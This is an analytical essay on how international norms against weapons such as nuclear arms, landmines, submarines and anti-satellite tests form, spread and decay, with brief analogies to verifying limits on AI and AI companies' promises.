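When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on special alert, and that September he said his warnings were not a bluff. The G20, which includes Russia, declared at its November 2022 summit that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia has not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none to retaliate with. This restraint is consistent with a norm against nuclear use, but Russian leaders also had reason to fear a Western military response and the loss of Chinese and Indian support. Historians can't tell how much each motive mattered without the leaders' private records.

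Russia has widened the circumstances in which it says it might use nuclear weapons. In 1993 it abandoned a pledge not to use them first, and in 2000 it lowered its stated threshold for using them. In November 2024 it lowered the threshold again, to cover some conventional attacks by non-nuclear states that have a nuclear power's support. Repeated threats may weaken the norm by making nuclear use a normal subject of discussion, even if Russia never carries them out.

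Limits on the size of arsenals have weakened further. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree to limit the number of weapons.

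The restraint on testing has also come under pressure. Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. Such suspicions are dangerous because the moratorium depends on reciprocity. Putin has said that Russia will test if the United States does, so one American explosion could lead both countries to resume testing.

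## The landmine ban, its spread and its losses

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it. In the early 1990s most armies owned these mines and considered them an ordinary, cheap way to protect a position. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning the weapon. These states promised to destroy their mines, whereas the nuclear powers had held back from using their weapons while building more.

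### How campaigners changed the argument

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price identified several methods that private groups in the campaign used to persuade governments to give up a weapon their own armies wanted.

Mines had been maiming farmers and children in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan for years before foreign governments treated this as a separate problem. Surgeons, deminers and aid workers began the campaign by documenting the victims. They published photographs and brought survivors to diplomatic conferences. Some of their numbers were too high, and the exaggeration helped the case for a ban, as it had with poison gas between the wars. A common estimate in the mid-1990s was that more than 100 million mines lay in the ground, but in 1998 the US State Department put the figure at 60 to 70 million.

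Price calls the second method grafting, or attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. The laws of war already required soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid causing unnecessary suffering. A mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and it may stay active for decades after a war. Campaigners could therefore present the ban as an application of existing rules. They also compared mines with chemical weapons, which governments had recently agreed to ban outright.

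Campaigners also reversed the burden of proof by demanding that armies show why mines were worth the harm. Governments had previously assumed that a weapon was acceptable unless critics could show otherwise, and few armies had studied the question. The Red Cross commissioned a retired British brigadier to examine 26 conflicts since 1940, and he found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. In April 1996, fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

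The Red Cross study was effective, but it used a test that most weapons would fail, since few weapons decide a war on their own. A minefield can still save a defending unit or delay an attack. Governments that accepted the study's argument in 1997 had not necessarily concluded that mines would be useless to them in an invasion.

Finally, campaigners shamed governments and companies. At diplomatic meetings they circulated a list of the states that supported a ban, and delegates checked whether their own country was on it. They also wrote to 47 American companies that had supplied parts for mines, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to stop. Most of these companies gave up little, because the parts were a tiny share of their business.

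### Canada's invitation

Governments first discussed mines under a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. In May 1996 the members agreed only to modest limits, such as requiring that mines be detectable, and allowed long delays before some of these took effect.

That October, Canada invited supporters of a ban to a strategy conference in Ottawa. Fifty states took part and 24 more observed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Governments willing to accept a complete ban would write the treaty, and the others could stay away or join later.

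At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay and permission to keep mines that protect anti-tank mines. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States had no veto. The other delegations refused its requests, and the United States declined to sign. Under consensus rules, the delegates would probably have had to choose between a weaker treaty and none.

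Members of the resulting Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty allows no reservations. It has no standing inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons, so the ICBL's own researchers do much of the checking and publish an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*.

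### Did the norm tip at a third?

The number of governments backing a ban rose as follows. The shares are of the 185 states that then belonged to the United Nations.

| Date | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996, end of the UN talks | about 40 | 22% |
| October 1996, Ottawa conference | 50 | 27% |
| May 1997 | about 60 | 32% |
| June 1997, Brussels declaration | 97 | 52% |
| December 1997, treaty signatures | 122 | 66% |

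About ten states joined between October and May, and about sixty in the next seven months. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, but they based the threshold partly on landmines, so the case isn't an independent test of it.

Canada's deadline could also explain why support grew faster after May 1997. A government that intended to sign the treaty in December had a reason to declare its support in the months before, whatever other governments did. Elections also brought new governments to power in Britain and France that May and June, and both soon supported the treaty. The figures can't separate the effect of imitation from the effects of the deadline and the elections.

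Petrova describes this kind of cascade as engineered by campaigners and leading states. That fits the landmine case better than an automatic process that starts once enough states have adopted the norm, because Canada and its partners chose the forum, the date and the terms.

### The states that stayed out

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty, but many governments outside it changed their conduct. More than fifty countries had once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the 2010s *Landmine Monitor* listed only about a dozen as producers or possible producers. Legal trade between states almost disappeared. In most years of that decade, *Landmine Monitor* confirmed new use by no more than three governments.

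The United States is the best evidence that the norm reached beyond the treaty's members. It banned exports in 1992, after lobbying by Vietnam veterans who went on to help found the ICBL. It has made no new anti-personnel mines since 1997, and its only known use between the 1991 Gulf War and the early 2020s was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. President Trump lifted those limits in 2020, and President Biden restored most of them in 2022. But American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also had little need for minefields, because they moved quickly and controlled the air.

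China gave up less, keeping a stockpile even though it stopped exporting mines in the 1990s and has voted for UN resolutions supporting the treaty. It fought no major war in which it might have used mines. The fall in trade also has a commercial explanation, because most potential buyers had joined the treaty and could no longer import mines. If that explains the fall, the treaty reduced exports without changing exporters' views of the weapon.

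India and Russia used mines when they saw a military need. By some estimates, India laid about two million along its border with Pakistan during a crisis in 2001 and 2002. Russia used them in Chechnya and, on a much larger scale, in Ukraine.

The political scientist Adam Bower studied these governments in *Norms Without the Great Powers*. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, he found that several states outside the treaty had partly adapted to the norm and said they would support a complete ban one day. He also found that some tried to avoid the treaty by promoting other legal rules that would still permit certain mines. Both findings suggest that these governments felt they had to respond to the norm. India's and Russia's conduct suggests that the norm restrained them mainly when they had little use for mines.

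### The withdrawals

Until 2025 no state had left the treaty. On 18 March that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. All five cited a growing military threat from Russia and argued that they could not rule out a weapon that Russia was using on a vast scale against Ukraine. They said they would still respect the laws of war and protect civilians.

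A member that wants to leave the treaty must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, unless the country is then in an armed conflict, in which case it remains bound until the conflict ends. The negotiators included this exception to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most wanted mines. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

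The rule against leaving during a war prevented Ukraine from withdrawing. Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, as The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports, but three weeks later it announced that it was suspending its obligations until the end of the war. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The ICBL's researchers called the suspension unlawful in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Theirs seems the better reading, because the rule would achieve nothing if members could suspend the treaty during a war.

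Ukraine had also received anti-personnel mines from the United States, which had previously limited its own use of them. Biden approved the transfer in November 2024 to help slow Russian advances, although the treaty forbade Ukraine, as a member, to accept the mines.

Other governments and campaigners objected, but the states that left faced few consequences. Several members sent the United Nations formal objections to Ukraine's suspension, and at least 80,000 people signed a petition against the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Global Rift notes that Canada still calls the treaty a core priority, but Canada is also a military ally of all five states. NATO did not exclude or penalise them. Jurkovich judges a norm by whether violators are punished, and by that test the norm was weak among these allies. But a state that leaves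 by the agreed procedure has not broken the treaty, so mild criticism is weaker evidence of a weak norm than it would be after a secret breach.

Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway and other states negotiated that treaty outside the UN's consensus forum, following the example of the landmine treaty, and it opened for signature in 2008. Lithuania's withdrawal, the first by any country, took effect on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the four defence ministers made their recommendation on mines. Lithuania gave similar reasons for leaving both treaties. The other four states that left the landmine treaty had never joined the one on cluster munitions.

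Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. None of the three belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Several members criticised the transfers, but the deliveries continued.

### What *Landmine Monitor 2026* found

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) lists 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, more than in any other country, and 1,602 in Syria, where the number rose by more than half.

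These totals are a poor measure of the norm's strength. They include people hurt by old shells and bombs, and many of Syria's victims were civilians returning home after the Assad government fell. Casualties can therefore rise after a war ends, even if nobody is laying new mines.

The researchers found new use of landmines by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by non-government armed groups in twelve countries. Of the five governments, only Ukraine's belongs to the treaty. Galka Reczko (2026) reports in *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines. Doing so would reverse part of the fall in production that followed the ban.

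Membership has changed less. The treaty had 166 members before the five withdrawals and has 162 now, because Lebanon joined in 2026. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the year before. According to Global Rift's account of the 2026 findings, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, including Croatia, which finished in March 2026.

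### A fragile norm or an exceptional threat?

One reading of the withdrawals is that the norm was always fragile because it spread without the main military powers. Most of the 122 signatories had no prospect of a major land war in 1997, so they gave up little by condemning mines. The treaty also bound its members whatever their enemies did. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the states that felt most exposed faced an enemy that had never accepted the ban, and five of them gave formal notice of withdrawal within about two months of each other in 2025.

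The dates when the five joined also support this reading. All joined after the treaty came into force in 1999: Lithuania in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. On the life-cycle model, late adopters often join to conform, so these five may have held the norm less firmly. But they may have joined late because they border Russia, in which case their location explains both why they joined late and why they left.

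On the other reading, a norm held by more than 150 states has lost a few members under an exceptional threat. All five states that withdrew are near Russia. No member in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia has followed, although many face armed conflict, and Lebanon joined soon after a war on its own territory. In the threshold models, one departure can set off a chain of others, but so far withdrawals have not spread beyond the region where the threat is greatest.

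Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the final negotiations, and its government argued in 2025 that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines. So a threat from Russia was not enough by itself to make a member leave. But Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, so it may also have had less need for mines than Finland or the Baltic states.

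The five states' justifications also fit the second reading, because they described a special danger and did not defend mines as an ordinary weapon for everyone. The states' plans for mass production count against that reading, since a government with factories and trained troops will find it easier to treat mines as normal again.

The second reading is more accurate about the treaty's membership, and the first about its power to restrain states that expect to fight. Counting members hides this difference because it treats every promise as equal. Finland's promise not to lay mines along its border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long, mattered more to the treaty's purpose than a similar promise from an island state that had never owned any mines.

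The landmine treaty's lack of exceptions probably made the withdrawals more likely. Reservations like those to the Geneva Protocol might have kept Finland and Poland in it. But both countries would then have kept stockpiles, and campaigners would have lost the simple rule that any mine in an army's possession is a violation.

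## Comparisons of norms that lasted and norms that failed

Historians cannot test whether the landmine treaty would have kept more members if it had allowed reservations, because governments wrote only one version. The treaty also set a simple rule, and the great powers stayed out of it, so historians cannot separate the effects of these two features by studying that treaty alone. Scholars who compare several norms can check whether outcomes differ when such features differ. But most of these studies cover only three to six norms, too few to separate more than one or two causes.

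### Three limits in one war

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro made one of the best-known comparisons in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). Between the world wars, governments tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. The Second World War then tested all three limits, mostly among the same governments, so the stakes of the war or the character of its leaders can't easily explain why one limit held and the others didn't.

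Legro judged the strength of each norm by three measures:

- Specificity is how well the rule defines what is allowed and forbidden, and how well people understand it.
- Durability is how long the rule has been in force and how well it has survived challenges.
- Concordance is how widely governments accept the rule in diplomacy and treaties.

He rated the submarine rule the strongest overall. Under a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship without first putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety, and more than forty states had accepted this by 1939. He ranked the ban on gas second because Italy had broken it and neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it. The limit on bombing was the weakest. Lawyers had drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but no government ratified them, and a disarmament conference in the 1930s failed to agree on any.

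If strong norms produce restraint, submarines should have been the most restrained and bombers the least.

| Limit | Strength of the norm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest | Germany abandoned the rule in stages from autumn 1939. Britain mostly kept it until April 1940. The United States dropped it on the day of Pearl Harbor. |
| Gas | Middle | The main powers did not use it against each other on the battlefield. |
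| Bombing of civilians | Weakest | Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Britain began bombing industry in German cities that May, and Germany began its main air campaign against London in September. |

Legro found that organisational culture, meaning a military's settled beliefs about how to fight, predicted these outcomes better. He inferred these beliefs from each military's peacetime doctrine, training and plans. Germany's submarine officers had prepared to attack merchant ships, whereas Britain's navy focused mainly on battleships and had little interest in using submarines that way. Britain's air force had built its identity around long-range bombing, while Germany's had trained more to support the army. No major army had made gas central to its way of fighting.

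The same rule bound the British and German navies, but they treated it differently. This difference is a serious problem for judging a norm by its text and signatories. By analogy, outsiders may predict an AI company's conduct better from the work its engineers have spent years preparing to do than from its published limits.

Culture does not explain everything either. The American navy also planned around battleships and had trained its submarines mainly to attack warships, but it ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of entering the war. Britain first bombed German industry days after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries and Winston Churchill became prime minister, so an aggressive air force was only one of several possible causes. The submarine rule was also harder to keep than the others, because a submarine that surfaced to give warning could be rammed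 or shot at. Legro's three measures leave out the burden a rule places on those who keep it.

### How norms decay

In a 2012 article, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that when states abandon a norm they once accepted, the process starts with violations that nobody punishes. Other states see that breaking the rule has few consequences and do the same, until people stop describing the new practice as a violation. Panke and Petersohn distinguished between norms that vanish quickly, those that erode slowly and those that give way to a competing norm.

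The submarine rule is their example of a sudden collapse. Another of their cases, the norm against mercenaries, declined slowly from the 1990s as governments hired private military companies for more and more tasks. Declarations of war are a plausible case of replacement. Governments have almost stopped issuing them, but since 1945 the United Nations Charter has required a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council.

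In *Norm challenges and norm death*, a later study of six cases, Panke and Petersohn (2016) asked why some successful challenges abolish a norm and others only narrow it. They argue that the challengers must first be stronger than the norm's defenders, and that the outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and whether its environment is changing. In their account, a precise norm in a changing environment is abolished because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new conditions, while a vague norm in a stable environment survives with a smaller scope.

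This complicates Finnemore and Sikkink's suggestion that clear norms spread more easily, since clarity may also make a norm brittle. A limit on AI written as a fixed amount of computing power would be precise, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The limit would stop serving its purpose unless people revised it.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) almost entirely reject the idea that norms die. They re-examined four norms said to have died, including those on mercenaries and submarines, and found that these had instead become obsolete, changed or been replaced. They argue that a norm belongs to a larger structure of rules that helps it recover, so even widespread violation doesn't show that it has died. In their view, a norm dies only when the activity it regulates disappears.

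Part of this dispute is about definitions. A scholar who defines the submarine norm as "surface and give warning" will say that it died, while one who defines it as "spare civilian sailors" can find it in the present laws of war. The broader definition makes survival almost certain, even though the norm did not protect merchant crews in 1942. For anyone relying on a particular promise, it matters more whether actors still keep that promise. Reviewing this research, Lesch and Zimmermann note that scholars have often reached competing conclusions because they define and measure a norm's strength differently.

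### Disputes that clarify and disputes that weaken

Open argument about a norm does not always damage it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In a dispute over application, people accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular situation or what it requires there. These disputes can make the rule clearer, and they are unavoidable because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case. In a dispute over validity, people ask why anyone should be bound by the norm at all. If that doubt spreads, violations become common and others stop condemning them.

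Their example of a dispute over how to apply a norm concerns the "responsibility to protect". In 2005 UN members agreed that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should act through the Security Council if it fails. Three years later a cyclone struck Myanmar, and its military rulers refused foreign help. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to apply the new norm. Other governments disagreed, and the argument established that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters unless the government is responsible for massive harm to its people. In 2009 a large majority of the General Assembly chose to work on carrying out the norm rather than renegotiate it.

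It may be too generous to say that the responsibility to protect was strengthened. Governments clarified the norm, but the Security Council applied it inconsistently, authorising force in Libya in 2011 and then failing to agree on a resolution on Syria. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call this inconsistency regrettable but say it leaves the norm's validity intact, although people in Syria gained little from that.

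Commercial whaling is their example of a dispute over validity. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium, with exceptions for indigenous communities and scientific research. Campaigners had helped secure the three-quarters majority by encouraging non-whaling developing countries to join the commission. By the end of the 1980s nobody was whaling commercially. Fewer than a third of the world's states had endorsed the ban, but nearly all the whaling states had accepted it, which suggests that winning over critical states can matter more than reaching Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold.

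At first the argument was mostly about the size of whale stocks and the exceptions for research. Later the whaling states increasingly argued that hunting plentiful species was legitimate and that the moratorium should end. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland in 2006, and Japan in 2019, after leaving the commission.

Their argument fits this sequence, but a change in incentives could also explain it. The United States had threatened to ban seafood imports from whaling countries and to exclude their boats from its fishing grounds. In 1988 it stopped allocating fish in those waters to any foreign country, so it could no longer use the second threat. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a government that has already decided to break a rule has a reason to start questioning it. Only three countries resumed commercial whaling, so the dispute weakened the ban without destroying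 it.

Deitelhoff, Zimmermann and three colleagues later extended the comparison to a book covering six disputes, including those over torture, the International Criminal Court and the slave trade, according to *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness*, an announcement from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) again concludes that disputes over a norm's validity weaken it, and adds that disputes over its application can also weaken it if they never end. The American disputes over what counts as torture fit this second finding.

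In *death to norms* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter argues that campaigners who press a government to clarify a doubtful practice could provoke it into asserting a right to continue. That matters because openly claiming that a rule no longer applies may do more harm than breaking the rule and denying it. But a government that is allowed to stay vague is harder to hold to any rule.

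The choice of cases affects all of this research. Carpenter quotes the political scientist Ryder McKeown's complaint about a "nice norm bias" in earlier work, which resembles the bias towards successes that critics found in the life-cycle model. Studies of decay correct for this bias but still choose famous norms, which had treaties, campaigners and archives. Researchers would rarely study a limit that a few rivals observed for a year and then quietly dropped. Many promises by AI companies are closer to such a limit than to the ban on the slave trade, so the survival of famous norms is a poor guide to whether those promises will last.

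### Inspections that reveal too much

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are often the problem, because an inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden missiles also learns how the base is defended. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in.

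Monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states cannot reach a deal. In a "closed" deal, each side avoids this problem by relying on its own satellites and spies, but this works only for things that outsiders can see.

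In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k per period. Success is worth G more to the arming state than the punishment it would face if caught, S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The arming state can be persuaded to comply in a closed deal when

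**δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**.

The left side is the largest reward the state could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

The demands on monitoring can rise quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let δ be 0.9 and let permanent peace be worth 10 in total. A conflict would leave the inspecting state with 6.5 and the arming state with 3, so S is 0.5. A successful secret programme would give the arming state 8, so G is 5, and each period of effort reduces its payoff by 0.1. τ must be at least 0.54 if the effort has an 8 percent chance of success per period, and at least 0.75 if the chance is 10 percent.

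If satellites and spies can't achieve that, the state has to admit inspectors, and a second limit applies. With an 8 percent chance of success, the deal fails if what the inspectors learn raises the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict from 6.5 percent to more than about 6.7 percent. Even a small military advantage from inspection is enough to prevent an agreement that both sides want.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. The superpowers agreed to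 inspections only in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little else, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Iraq is the most striking of these cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Iraq's fear was well founded, but it was probably not the only cause of the war. Saddam also wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he still had the weapons, and some American officials wanted to remove him whatever inspectors found.

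### Technology with civilian uses

Monitoring is harder when a technology has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology does, so dual use alone can't explain why states control some weapons and not others. They distinguish two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see if they looked closely.

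Vaynman and Volpe find that agreement is least likely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated into the military and the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone". Uranium enrichment plants fall outside it. They can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need to go inside, but countries have few such plants, and inspectors can visit them without learning much about the rest of the army or the economy. Warships also fall outside it because, although they are central to a navy, inspectors can identify them without going aboard.

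Much of AI seems to fall into this zone. The same model can write software for a bank or find weaknesses in an enemy's network, and companies and armies use AI in many places. Inspection also carries a danger that it did not for warships, because anyone who gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them and leave with the capability. Counting the chips in a data centre would expose less, but inspectors would also learn less about what the owner was doing with them.

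In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security argue that the success of past arms control depended on whether it was desirable and feasible. Control is desirable when governments think a weapon's cruelty or its danger to stability outweighs its military value. Gas, for example, was repugnant and of doubtful military value, whereas submarines were too useful to give up. Control is feasible when the rule draws a clear line, states can check that others are complying, and only a few countries need to agree for it to succeed.

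These conditions make a general ban on military uses of AI very unlikely, because AI is useful for too many things. Scharre and Lamberth see better prospects for limits on particular uses, such as those involving nuclear weapons. Limits on software are especially hard to verify, because an owner can update a weapon after an inspection and change what it does without changing how it looks. As possible solutions, Scharre and Lamberth suggest more intrusive inspections, limits on a system's physical features or observable behaviour, and controls on computing hardware.

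The two conditions help to sort past cases, but they are harder to apply in advance. People learn how useful a weapon is partly by using it, and their view of its cruelty can change, as it did with landmines. Vaynman and Volpe's two features are more promising for prediction because researchers can often judge them before negotiations begin.

### Two promises without a treaty

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Astronauts and cosmonauts on the International Space Station took shelter in their spacecraft. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. It asked other countries to do the same but did not make its promise depend on theirs.

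Canada made the same pledge within weeks, and by 2024 more than 35 countries had done so, including Japan, Britain and all the members of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call for such commitments, with Russia and China against and India abstaining. No further test of this kind became publicly known in the first three years after the American pledge.

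The absence of destructive anti-satellite missile tests since the 2022 pledge is weaker evidence of a norm than it appears. Only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and Russia, China and India made no pledge. Most of the other signatories were not capable of such a test. The United States had already tested in 2008 and kept its missiles, and the pledge does not cover jamming, lasers or the use of the weapon in war. Destructive tests were also rare before the pledge, with only four from 2007 through 2021, so a few years without one could be chance. Debris threatens the tester's own satellites too, which gives every space power a selfish reason to stop.

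A breach would at least be obvious, because radars on the ground can track the fragments without anyone inspecting a launch site. Coe and Vaynman would expect this of a limit that rivals can agree on.

Hacking leaves less reliable traces. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies compete. Their promise did not cover ordinary spying. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before and was threatening sanctions. China made a similar promise to Britain in October, and the G20 endorsed the principle in November.

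The security company FireEye counted intrusions by groups it linked to China. It found more than 60 a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces as well as American pressure. The figures also cover only intrusions the company detected, so a move to fewer and stealthier operations would look much the same as restraint.

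American officials accused China of breaking the promise in 2018. That December, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets from companies around the world. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the United States had less to offer in return for restraint. The promise was also hard to apply, because designs stolen from an aircraft manufacturer can help both an air force and a rival company. A government accused of commercial theft can therefore say it was only spying, which the agreement allowed.

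## Experiments on weapon taboos and tipping points

Experimenters randomly assign people to different versions of a situation, so they can separate causes that occurred together in the Chinese commercial hacking case. In survey experiments on norms, people read about a fictional crisis and say what their government should do. In group experiments, participants play a repeated game for money, and researchers observe whether a shared habit forms, spreads or gives way to another.

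### Two imaginary nuclear strikes

Americans who held a taboo on nuclear weapons would reject a nuclear strike even if it worked better than the alternatives. Press, Sagan and Valentino tested this in a 2011 survey, reported in *Atomic Aversion*. Respondents read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the American military could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. Three groups of about 150 people read versions that differed in how likely the conventional strike was to succeed.

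| Chance of destroying the laboratory | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Nuclear 90%, conventional 90% | 19% |
| Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |

People had some aversion to nuclear weapons, since four out of five chose the conventional strike when the two were equally effective. But a taboo would have kept the share choosing the nuclear strike near 19 percent in all three groups. Because the groups were small, the difference between any two has a margin of error of 10 or 11 points, so the rise from 19 to 39 percent is well established, while the rise from 39 to 51 percent barely exceeds the margin.

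Opponents of the nuclear strike mainly feared a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. In a later study, Sagan and Valentino showed people arguments against nuclear use, followed by counterarguments. Most of the arguments lost their effect, but the warning about precedent still reduced support, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. This concern is closer to Schelling's idea of a line that everyone gains from keeping than to moral revulsion.

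In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to recreate the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Stanford News (2017) describes the story they gave a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. More than 10,000 American troops had died, and a ground invasion would probably kill another 20,000. The president could instead attack a major Iranian city. Depending on the version, the attack was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

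War on the Rocks reports that most respondents preferred either of the strikes that would kill 100,000 people to the invasion, but not the one that would kill 2 million. The survey also asked whether they would approve if the president ordered the attack. Sagan said at Harvard that almost 60 percent would approve even with 2 million deaths, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Some people who would not have chosen the strike themselves would therefore accept it from a president, and a leader worried about public reaction may care more about whether people would approve than about what they would choose.

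*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario to measure how much the lives of American troops affect these choices. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave 2,957 American adults versions that either left out troop deaths or said the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 troops. Support for a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians rose from 14 percent with no mention of troop deaths to 50 percent when 40,000 troops would die. For a strike killing 2 million, it rose from 15 to 36 percent. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 troops.

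These respondents were not consistently weighing costs and benefits either. The researchers first offered half of them the smaller strike and half the larger one, as an alternative to the ground war. They then asked everyone to choose one of three options, which were the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, 32 percent chose one of the two nuclear options. Among those who had first seen the larger one, 40 percent did. Both groups had the same three options, so seeing the larger strike first had apparently made the smaller one look acceptable by contrast. One respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". If leaders react the same way, the order in which advisers present military options could affect whether a president uses nuclear weapons.

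Support also varied with respondents' views on punishment and their political party. The researchers asked about eight attitudes they associated with punishment, such as favouring the death penalty. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. Republicans chose the strikes about twice as often as Democrats, but highly punitive members of the two parties differed little.

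About 70 percent of all choices in the 2024 surveys were for continuing the ground war, so support for nuclear use was lower than in 2015. This difference does not show that the norm grew stronger, because the later sample came from a paid online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and most versions of the story put fewer American lives at risk.

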